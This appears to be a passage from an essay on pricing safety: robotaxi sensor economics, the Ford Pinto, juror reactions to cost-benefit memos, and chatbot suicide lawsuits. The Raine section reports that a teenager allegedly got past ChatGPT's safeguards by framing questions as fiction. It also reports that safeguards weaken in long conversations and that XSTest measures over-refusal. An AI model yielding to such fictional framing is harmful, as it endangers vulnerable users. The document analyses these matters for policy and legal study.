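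The estimate for deaths is weaker. If robotaxis were no better than people at avoiding deaths, the fleet would be involved in 7.2 deaths a year, and the sensor would be worth $2,556 per car on deaths alone. If they avoided 95 percent of deaths, matching Waymo's record on serious crashes, the sensor would be worth $128 per car on deaths alone. The injury benefit of about $616 just covers the sensor's $600 cost without counting deaths, so in this example the company can decide without knowing how well robotaxis avoid deaths, which would take hundreds of millions of miles to establish.

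Even without the sensor, the fleet averts 5.76 deaths a year compared with human drivers, a benefit of about $82 million. That is a reason to release the cars, but it has no bearing on whether to buy the sensor. A company whose only standard is "better than a human driver" could stop adding safety measures well before it has done what strict balancing requires.

### Releasing cars that are only somewhat safer

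*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, makes the best-known argument for early release. It models many possible futures and compares releasing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saves more lives in most of those futures, because human drivers go on causing fatal crashes at the usual rate while the cars are being improved. Over decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

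Neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin has made a similar case from Waymo's own data, comparing faster release to ending a drug trial early because the treatment plainly works. His analysis covered nearly 100 million miles and found 91 percent fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025).

The sensor example shows how much this argument depends on how safe the car already is. Suppose that fitting the sensor would delay the whole fleet by a year, and that people would drive the 600 million miles instead. If the cars are 80 percent safer than human drivers, the delay results in 5.76 more deaths, and the sensor, which saves 0.36 lives a year, takes 16 years to make up for them. If the cars are only 10 percent safer, the delay results in 0.72 more deaths. But that fleet would be involved in 6.48 deaths a year, so a sensor that prevents a quarter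 of them saves 1.62 lives a year and makes up for the delay in less than six months. The case for releasing the cars without waiting for an improvement is therefore much stronger for a car like Waymo's than for the barely better car in RAND's title argument, unless the improvement takes many years or can only come from experience on the road.

A 10 percent reduction in deaths is also nearly impossible to confirm. At the human rate, 25 billion miles of driving would produce 300 deaths. Chance alone typically shifts a count that size by about 17, so a shortfall of 30 would be barely distinguishable from chance. A company that claims to be slightly safer than human drivers must therefore rely on injury data or simulations, which it has a strong incentive to interpret in its own favor.

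The argument also assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by the New York campaign group Open Plans, predicts that robotaxis would add traffic to the city, partly because they would drive around empty for lack of parking. Passengers who switch from a bus or train also move to a more dangerous way of travelling. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before crashes went up. This reply understates Waymo's case, since a mile with 82 percent fewer injury crashes carries less than a fifth of the usual risk, but it does not address the added risk to passengers who switch from public transport.

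### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor, are persistent critics of "better than a human driver" as a standard. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that a car can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable if it moves risk from one group to another or drives in ways that would be negligent for a person.

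To illustrate the first problem, suppose that over 600 million miles human drivers would kill six people in cars and 1.2 pedestrians, while a robotaxi fleet would kill one person in a car and three pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 7.2 to four, so applying a single VSL favours the robotaxis, even though pedestrians are two and a half times as likely to die. Waymo's figures show no such shift. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 percent, more than the average for all crashes. The objection is a good reason to publish separate figures for pedestrians, as Waymo does, and it would be stronger against a company that did not.

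Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also looks beyond crashes. It describes a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with the victim still underneath. Another robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them around the small, poor Tenderloin district. A stranded car that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death that crash statistics don't include.

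These are mistakes that a human driver would seldom make. The journalist David Zipper also stresses them in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), with examples such as cars that drive into floodwater or through an active crime scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that such failures should be judged by how often they happen compared with the mistakes that people make and robotaxis don't. That reply is right for injuries, because a strange crash is no worse for the victim than a familiar one and Waymo's totals include both. It is weaker for blocked ambulances, which the totals leave out, and for failures that could affect the whole fleet at once, since one software update changes every car and Waymo's record combines the results of many versions.

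Negligent driving is the hardest problem for pricing. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after reports of further violations, NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 cars. Suppose, for illustration, that such violations by the 10,000 invented robotaxis would kill one child every 50 years. Preventing those deaths would be worth $284,000 a year, or about $28 per car. If the only reliable fix were to keep the cars away from school routes every morning, the lost fares would probably exceed that amount, and strict balancing would let the cars keep illegally passing school buses.

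Few people would accept that result, and American regulators do not work that way. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA looks for dangerous patterns of behaviour and has not traditionally excused them just because a vehicle is safe overall. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

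Pricing a child's death at double the VSL would raise the benefit to only $57 per car. A better answer is to treat certain traffic laws as fixed requirements and weigh costs against benefits for everything else. Koopman proposes something close to this in an interview with the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, where he says a company should first make the car acceptable in every respect and only then optimise for safety or profit. A company could still use the sensor calculation under this scheme, but not to decide whether a robotaxi may pass a school bus.

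### Safer than which driver?

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Before releasing new software, Waymo also compares it with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. It cannot calculate such a driver's crash rate on real streets, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

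Robotaxis also compete most directly with professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* estimates that New York's for-hire vehicles are 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* says that, on the report's figures, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of the for-hire fleet. City Journal objects that the report drew on two incompatible sources, one of which used a broad definition of serious injury that included concussions and fractures. It also notes that yellow taxis came out worse than average on injuries and deaths but about ten times better on serious injuries, which is hard to believe. The figure of 14 is therefore probably far too high. It is still fair to object to using the average driver as the baseline, because a city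 that replaces taxi drivers with robotaxis needs to know how safely those drivers drove.

Britain has written a stricter standard into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles with two aims, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use must make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim tests total harm, as the American comparisons do. The first sets a tougher standard, which the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) describes as higher than that of the average driver.

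The principles are not yet in force. The government published ten in draft in June 2026, on matters such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned in an earlier consultation that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, because how well people drive depends on experience, impairment and conditions.

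Judging behaviour answers much of Koopman and Widen's objection, because a careful and competent driver stops for a school bus, and a car must do the same however safe it is on average. But the standard does not consider the sensor's price. If a car without the sensor would miss a pedestrian whom a careful driver would see, it fails, even if the sensor costs $50,000. A company whose car already drives as well as a careful person has no reason under the standard to buy the sensor, however cheap it is.

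### What the public will accept

Surveys suggest that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a 2019 study of Chinese respondents, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies with 4,566 participants, many of whom would not use a self-driving car unless it was extremely safe. The researchers attributed this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, which gives them little reason to use a car that is merely safer than the average driver.

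Both studies were done before robotaxis became common in American cities, and attitudes may have changed. Five times as safe means 80 percent fewer crashes, and Waymo has reached that for injuries. For deaths, it means 0.24 per 100 million miles, the rate assumed for the invented fleet. Showing a rate that low by the rule of three would take 1.25 billion miles without a death.

Reactions to real incidents seem to depend more on blame than on whether anyone died. According to NBC Bay Area, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The pedestrian survived, but California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed a neighbourhood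 cat called KitKat, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* described an outcry and calls for tighter regulation. Three months later, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations.

In August 2026, by contrast, a pedestrian died in Dallas after another vehicle threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car, which had slowed down. Alvarez (2026) reported the death under the headline *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Koopman expects people to keep comparing robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because "this is what society will demand in practice", though he doubts this is the best way to reduce total harm.

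A company that prices each death at $14.2 million will underestimate what some crashes cost it. Cruise, for example, lost its business over an accident that killed nobody. If the sensor prevented such crashes, it could be worth far more than $1,130 per car to the company, although its value to the people on the road would be the same.

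## How juries and the public judged priced lives after the Ford Pinto

Cruise lost its business over a crash, but a company can also pay heavily for a calculation it made years before one. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s. The popular account combines two real figures that concern different problems. It says that Ford calculated that compensating the dead would cost less than fitting an $11 part, and that a jury ordered the company to pay $125 million.

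### The $11 memo

The $11 comes from an internal memo by two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, about fires caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) printed their figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths averted | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries averted | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
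| Burned vehicles averted | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures, the change would have cost nearly three times as much as the harm it prevented. But the magazine printed them under a heading that refers to a "static rollover test", which concerns fuel leaking from a car that has turned over. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that Ford did the study because it expected a new federal safety rule. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group critical of Ford, also describes the memo as an argument against the regulator's fuel-system standard.

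The Pinto's weakness was in rear-end crashes. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) alleged that Ford's engineers had discovered before production that such crashes would easily rupture the fuel system, and that managers kept the design because the factory was already tooled for it. The article put the toll at 500 burn deaths "by conservative estimates". Readers learned of the accusation and the memo in the same year, and the memo came to look like Ford's reason for not changing the tank.

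Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, rebutted this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the litigation blog Overlawyered, he explained that the memo was not about Pintos, rear-end crashes or what Ford would owe in court. The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry. Schwartz traced the $200,000 to the regulator, NHTSA, which had estimated what a traffic death cost society, mostly in lost earnings. Viscusi attributes the figure to typical court awards, which also consist largely of lost earnings. According to WardsAuto, Schwartz counted 27 deaths from Pinto fires after rear-end crashes. The Center for Auto Safety cites a similar figure, the 26 fire deaths that NHTSA reported in 1978.

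### The $125 million verdict

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns over his whole body.

Schwartz's correction does not show that the Pinto was safe. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal set out the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, as appeal courts do after a verdict. The Pinto had only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space behind the axle, far less than any other American car, and exposed bolts that could puncture the fuel tank. Ford's own tests at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space,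 which together would have kept the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour in a collision like Gray's.

After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge required Grimshaw to accept a reduction of the punitive award to $3.5 million or face a new trial, and the appeal court upheld that decision.

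Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But he dates the memo to 1973, and Gray's car left the factory in October 1971, so the memo cannot have influenced the design of its fuel tank. In describing what Ford's managers knew, the appeal court relied on the crash tests and on Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run them. It also cited a 1971 report on how much Ford would save by delaying the fixes.

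In 1980, however, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in the deaths of three young women in another Pinto. Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recounted that Ford got the trial moved some fifty miles to escape local prejudice.

A sound calculation could have favoured fixing the tank. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats. Fitting the $15.30 package to that many cars would have cost about $23 million, or $850,000 per death if it had prevented all 27 deaths in Schwartz's count. At $200,000 per death, the package would have cost more than its benefits were worth. In today's prices, however, the cost is about $6.5 million per death, less than half the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million. At that VSL, the benefits would have slightly exceeded the cost even if the package had prevented only half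 of those deaths, without counting burn injuries.

Viscusi mainly criticizes Ford's analysis for pricing deaths by lost income instead of by what people would pay to reduce the risk. He is right, though Ford could not have looked up a better figure. In 1976, Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first wage studies, which valued a life at only about $200,000 in 1967 dollars.

General Motors had a document similar to Ford's. In 1973 its engineer Edward Ivey used $200,000 per death to calculate that preventing every fuel-fed fire was worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a death was "really beyond value". In 1999, lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu told a Los Angeles jury that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to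 about $1.1 billion. Viscusi calculates that, at a VSL of $7 million, the safety benefit would have been $77 per car, nine times the cost of the fix.

The jurors may have punished General Motors for pricing lives at all, for pricing them too low, or for selling a car it knew could burn. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them", which suggests the first reason. But a memo about a danger also proves the company knew of it, and we can't tell from the verdict alone which reason mattered most.

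### What mock jurors punished

Viscusi tried to separate them by experiment. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service an invented case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main scenarios, a safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per death. The company had kept the old design. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages and how much. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more accounts.

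| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis pricing a death at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis pricing a death at $3 million, NHTSA's VSL | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of its use in improving safety | 76% | $1 million |

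The median award was nearly three times as large against a company that valued lives almost four times as highly, at the government's figure. Viscusi suspects that jurors started from the company's figure and felt they had to award more than that to make the company care more about safety. It is less clear whether analysis also makes jurors more likely to punish a company at all. The abstract of Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) reports that it does, but his 2015 summary of the same experiment reports no change in how often jurors punished.

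Under strict balancing, the company that used NHTSA's VSL was right to keep the old design, because the new one cost $4 million for a benefit of $3 million. Under ALARP it would have been wrong, because the cost was about 1.3 times the benefit, well below even the lowest of HSE's rule-of-thumb factors, 2. A juror who thought the company should have paid for the redesign was therefore expecting no more than British law requires of employers. But ALARP does not explain why a higher VSL should lead to a higher award, since a company that prices lives higher is closer to meeting the ALARP standard.

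The last row of the table is the most useful for a company. Participants in that group learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that "might save more lives at less cost". The median award fell to the level for a company that had done no analysis. This company had defended the price and also given jurors other lives to weigh against the ten.

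Explaining the economics directly to jurors worked less well. In a second experiment reported by Viscusi (2002) in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions written to produce economically efficient awards. Judges may do better. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk.

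These answers came from people who read short written cases, heard no witnesses and did not have to agree with eleven others. The law professor Richard Lempert criticised related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie on jurors' hindsight in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards: Failures of a Social Science Case for Change*. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research, including a book Viscusi had co-written, because Exxon, which was contesting a punitive award before the court, had partly funded the research. The basic result is still plausible. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi's paper, Robert MacCoun wrote that it should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy.

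### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have found the same hostility outside the courtroom. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that merely comparing it with money is an offence, and calls such a comparison a taboo trade-off. The idea of a sacred value resembles the philosophical claim that life and money cannot be measured on the same scale, but it describes how people react and leaves open whether they are right.

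In their first experiment, students from campus political groups rated ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and forbidden ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. The researchers built an index of outrage from the students' anger, their harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the deal, and their willingness to shun such people. The index averaged 4.48 for the forbidden purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either, but there were only 12 of them.

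The second experiment is closer to a company's decision. The researchers told 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Some read that Robert decided easily and quickly, others that he found the choice very difficult and thought for a long time. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries. When he saved the child, outrage was 1.51 if he had decided quickly and 3.43 if he had thought for a long time. People thought less of him for having considered the money, even when he made the choice they wanted.

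Other participants read that Robert had one liver for two dying boys. Here the effect of deliberation reversed, with outrage averaging 3.18 when he thought hard and 4.37 when he decided quickly. People expect a manager to weigh one life against another but resent him for weighing a life against salaries. This fits Viscusi's result for the company that pointed to other lives its money could save. It also suggests that an AI company would meet less hostility if it compared a safeguard with other ways the same engineers could protect users, provided it then carried them out.

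We can learn only a limited amount about the VSL from Johnny, because he has a name and will die without the operation. But by the time a case reaches a jury, the victim has a name too. In a lawsuit over an escalator, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", while jurors never see the people the design protected.

People may be more accepting of cost-benefit decisions when they see the alternatives. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules and thinking style affected participants' approval of a harmful decision when they judged it in isolation, but that total harm mattered when they judged both options side by side. Jurors in a product case usually see one design and one victim, which is the less favourable condition for a company that balanced costs and benefits.

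### What surveys ask about AI risk

General surveys about AI show that people will give up speed for safety, but not how much. In spring 2025 Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

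A company can't derive a risk limit from either result. Neither question included a probability of harm or a price, and someone who wants AI "proved safe" may mean a risk of one in a million or no risk at all. Respondents in the robotaxi surveys at least said how many times safer than human drivers the cars should be. Respondents in the two general surveys also gave up nothing by choosing caution, whereas users of a slower or more restricted chatbot would notice the difference.

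### Why a company might not write it down

American courts let plaintiffs demand a company's internal documents. An AI company that writes down how much it would pay to prevent a death should therefore expect a jury to read that figure, perhaps in a lawsuit like those families have already brought against chatbot makers.

Viscusi's invented car company would spend the least by skipping both the redesign and the analysis. Suppose that all ten families sue, and that each receives $800,000 in compensation plus the median punitive award. A company that did no analysis pays $18 million in total, less than the $40 million redesign, while a company that used the government's VSL pays $108 million. In practice the incentive to skip both still exists but is weaker, because many victims never sue and judges often cut large awards, as the judge in Grimshaw's case did.

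Viscusi believes that General Motors learned this lesson. In 2014 the company began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while they were moving, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. In 2007 it had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that it had ever estimated the deaths. GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the switch. At the VSL of the time, $9.1 million, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, enough to justify the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, and preventing that many deaths would have been worth $455 million.

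GM had meanwhile told staff in a memo to avoid "judgment words" in documents, including "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety". Officials classed the switch as a matter of customer convenience. Viscusi admits that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this culture, and a company can neglect safety for other reasons. But the ban on these words looks like lawyers' advice, and it made the danger harder for GM's own managers to see.

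Directors and regulators could not check an AI company's decision if its only record was an executive's impression that the risk seemed small. If the company had written that a filter would prevent two deaths a year, they could ask how it reached that estimate and compare it with later incidents.

Hiding the documents is risky too. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that a Mississippi judge threw out a verdict in Ford's favour, and ordered the company to pay more than $200,000 of the plaintiffs' expenses, because it had waited until the trial began to hand over thousands of pages. Among the mock jurors, 85 percent wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis.

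Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company followed the federal procedure for analysing regulations, used the Department of Transportation's VSL and found that a safeguard failed the test, it could show the analysis to a jury in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it themselves. If the safeguard passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would have no protection. The safe harbour would remove much of a company's reason to stay silent, but it would also stop plaintiffs from using a document that might be the best evidence of what the company knew.

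### A mistake about risk, or a fair objection?

Viscusi thinks that jurors who punish these analyses are making a mistake, because companies will respond by not doing them. The size of the awards in his experiment supports him most clearly. If jurors mainly resented a company for choosing its own value for a life, using the regulator's figure should have lowered the award. Instead, the median award nearly tripled when the company used the regulator's higher figure. It is hard to justify charging a company more because it valued its customers' lives more.

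The other reading is that people rightly object when a company prices a risk that somebody else bears. The economic case for the VSL rests on what the people at risk would pay. Gray never had the chance to pay $15.30 for a safer tank, and nothing in Viscusi's description suggests that his invented company offered its customers the better design for $400. Viscusi adds that people might also be angry because a defect takes away safety that the buyer expected, whereas a buyer who turns down an optional safety feature has made a choice. People usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

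On whether to punish at all, this second reading seems to me-too strong a point for Viscusi to dismiss as bias.

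## Chatbots, self-harm and the legal test of reasonable care

Under American law, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect the precaution to prevent, even though jurors may resent a company that prices lives. Families who lost someone to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot are asking courts to hold AI companies to this negligence standard. Analysts can estimate most of the numbers needed to apply it to a robotaxi, but they do not even know whether a chatbot causes more suicides than it prevents.

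### The barge in New York harbour

The best-known statement of the test comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept him aboard. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

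B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Written this way, the formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk, which few precautions do. If a precaution lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, the test in its marginal form is

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

This is marginal cost-benefit balancing, which a court enforces after the accident. Hand followed the same logic when he divided the damages. An attendant could not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking away or hitting the tanker, but he would have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps. The owner recovered everything for the collision but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant would have prevented only the sinking.

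Most of the chatbot suits also claim that the product's design was defective. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many states follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there who shows that a design caused an injury can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which matters a great deal when nobody has figures for either. The jury weighs how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

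### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI's companion chatbots, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Garcia said the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report harmful conversations.

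The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument, at least at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury weighed the missing precautions. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a stricter measure than an age check or a warning. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*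 (2026). The company had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Much of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* concerns safeguards that OpenAI had already built or once used. The parents allege that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics but never ended any of Adam's conversations about self-harm. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model in its guidelines to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation.

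The Raines also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before a Google event. They read a later OpenAI document as showing that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. On those tests, the model scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The family wants damages and a court order for age verification, parental controls, automatic termination of conversations that mention suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

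OpenAI mainly disputes causation. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had consulted other sources and got around the safeguards by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company does accept that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

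In early 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and recommended hearing them in San Francisco, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more private suits in October, which the lawyers expected to join the coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring the four suits, said one concerned the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, and Florida had done so in June.

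The Raines want age verification and parental controls, but these could not have helped the three adults who died in these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight suits that the original petition described. Two of the dead were 16 and 17, and the others were 23, 26 and 48.

### What the numbers would have to be

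The loss is the easiest term in the formula to fill in. The Department of Transportation's VSL is $14.2 million per death. Most suicidal crises pass, and about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. That is a good reason to use the same figure for suicide as for any other death, even though someone in a crisis may not want to pay for a lower risk of dying.

The probability is much harder to estimate. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced the models those people were using. It also doesn't measure harm, because it counted people who were already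 in danger and mentioned it to ChatGPT, and some of them may have been safer for having done so.

A count of suicides among users would also not show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If ChatGPT changed that number by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, a loss or gain of about $10 billion. Such a change would be very hard to detect in national statistics, which vary by more than 1 percent from year to year for other reasons.

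The lawsuits are evidence of harm in particular cases, but people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 30 credited it with stopping them from acting on or having suicidal thoughts. The results were self-reported and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway, but it does make it hard to assume that the benefit is zero.

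The effect of each safeguard is equally uncertain. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an updated model had given the responses it wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. That is a real improvement in the model's answers, but nobody knows how many deaths better answers prevent, and applying the formula requires an estimate of that number.

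### The burden on everyone else

Since OpenAI already had software that could refuse requests, the engineering cost of a cut-off was probably small. Most of the burden would fall on users whom the safeguard stopped by mistake, a problem researchers call over-refusal. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A version of Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Models have changed a great deal since then, but any filter that reacts to the subject of a conversation still risks refusing harmless requests. A nurse, a novelist, a student writing about *Hamlet* and a parent grieving for a child all have good reasons to mention suicide. Sam Altman's complaint about ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions concerned this burden on users.

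Age checks impose a different burden, which falls on adults mistaken for minors. In January 2026, OpenAI began to introduce software that estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. Adults whom it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. If it misjudged 1 percent of 800 million users in this way, 8 million adults would have to choose between proving their age and using a restricted product. Proving their age can put their privacy at risk. In 2025, hackers obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord from a contractor, and some of those users had submitted the photos to prove their age.

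Human review of conversations would be more accurate than a filter, but users might stop confiding in the chatbot if they know that a stranger or their parents may read what they write. The safeguard would then lose some of its benefit, in addition to reducing users' privacy.

### When ending the conversation pays for itself

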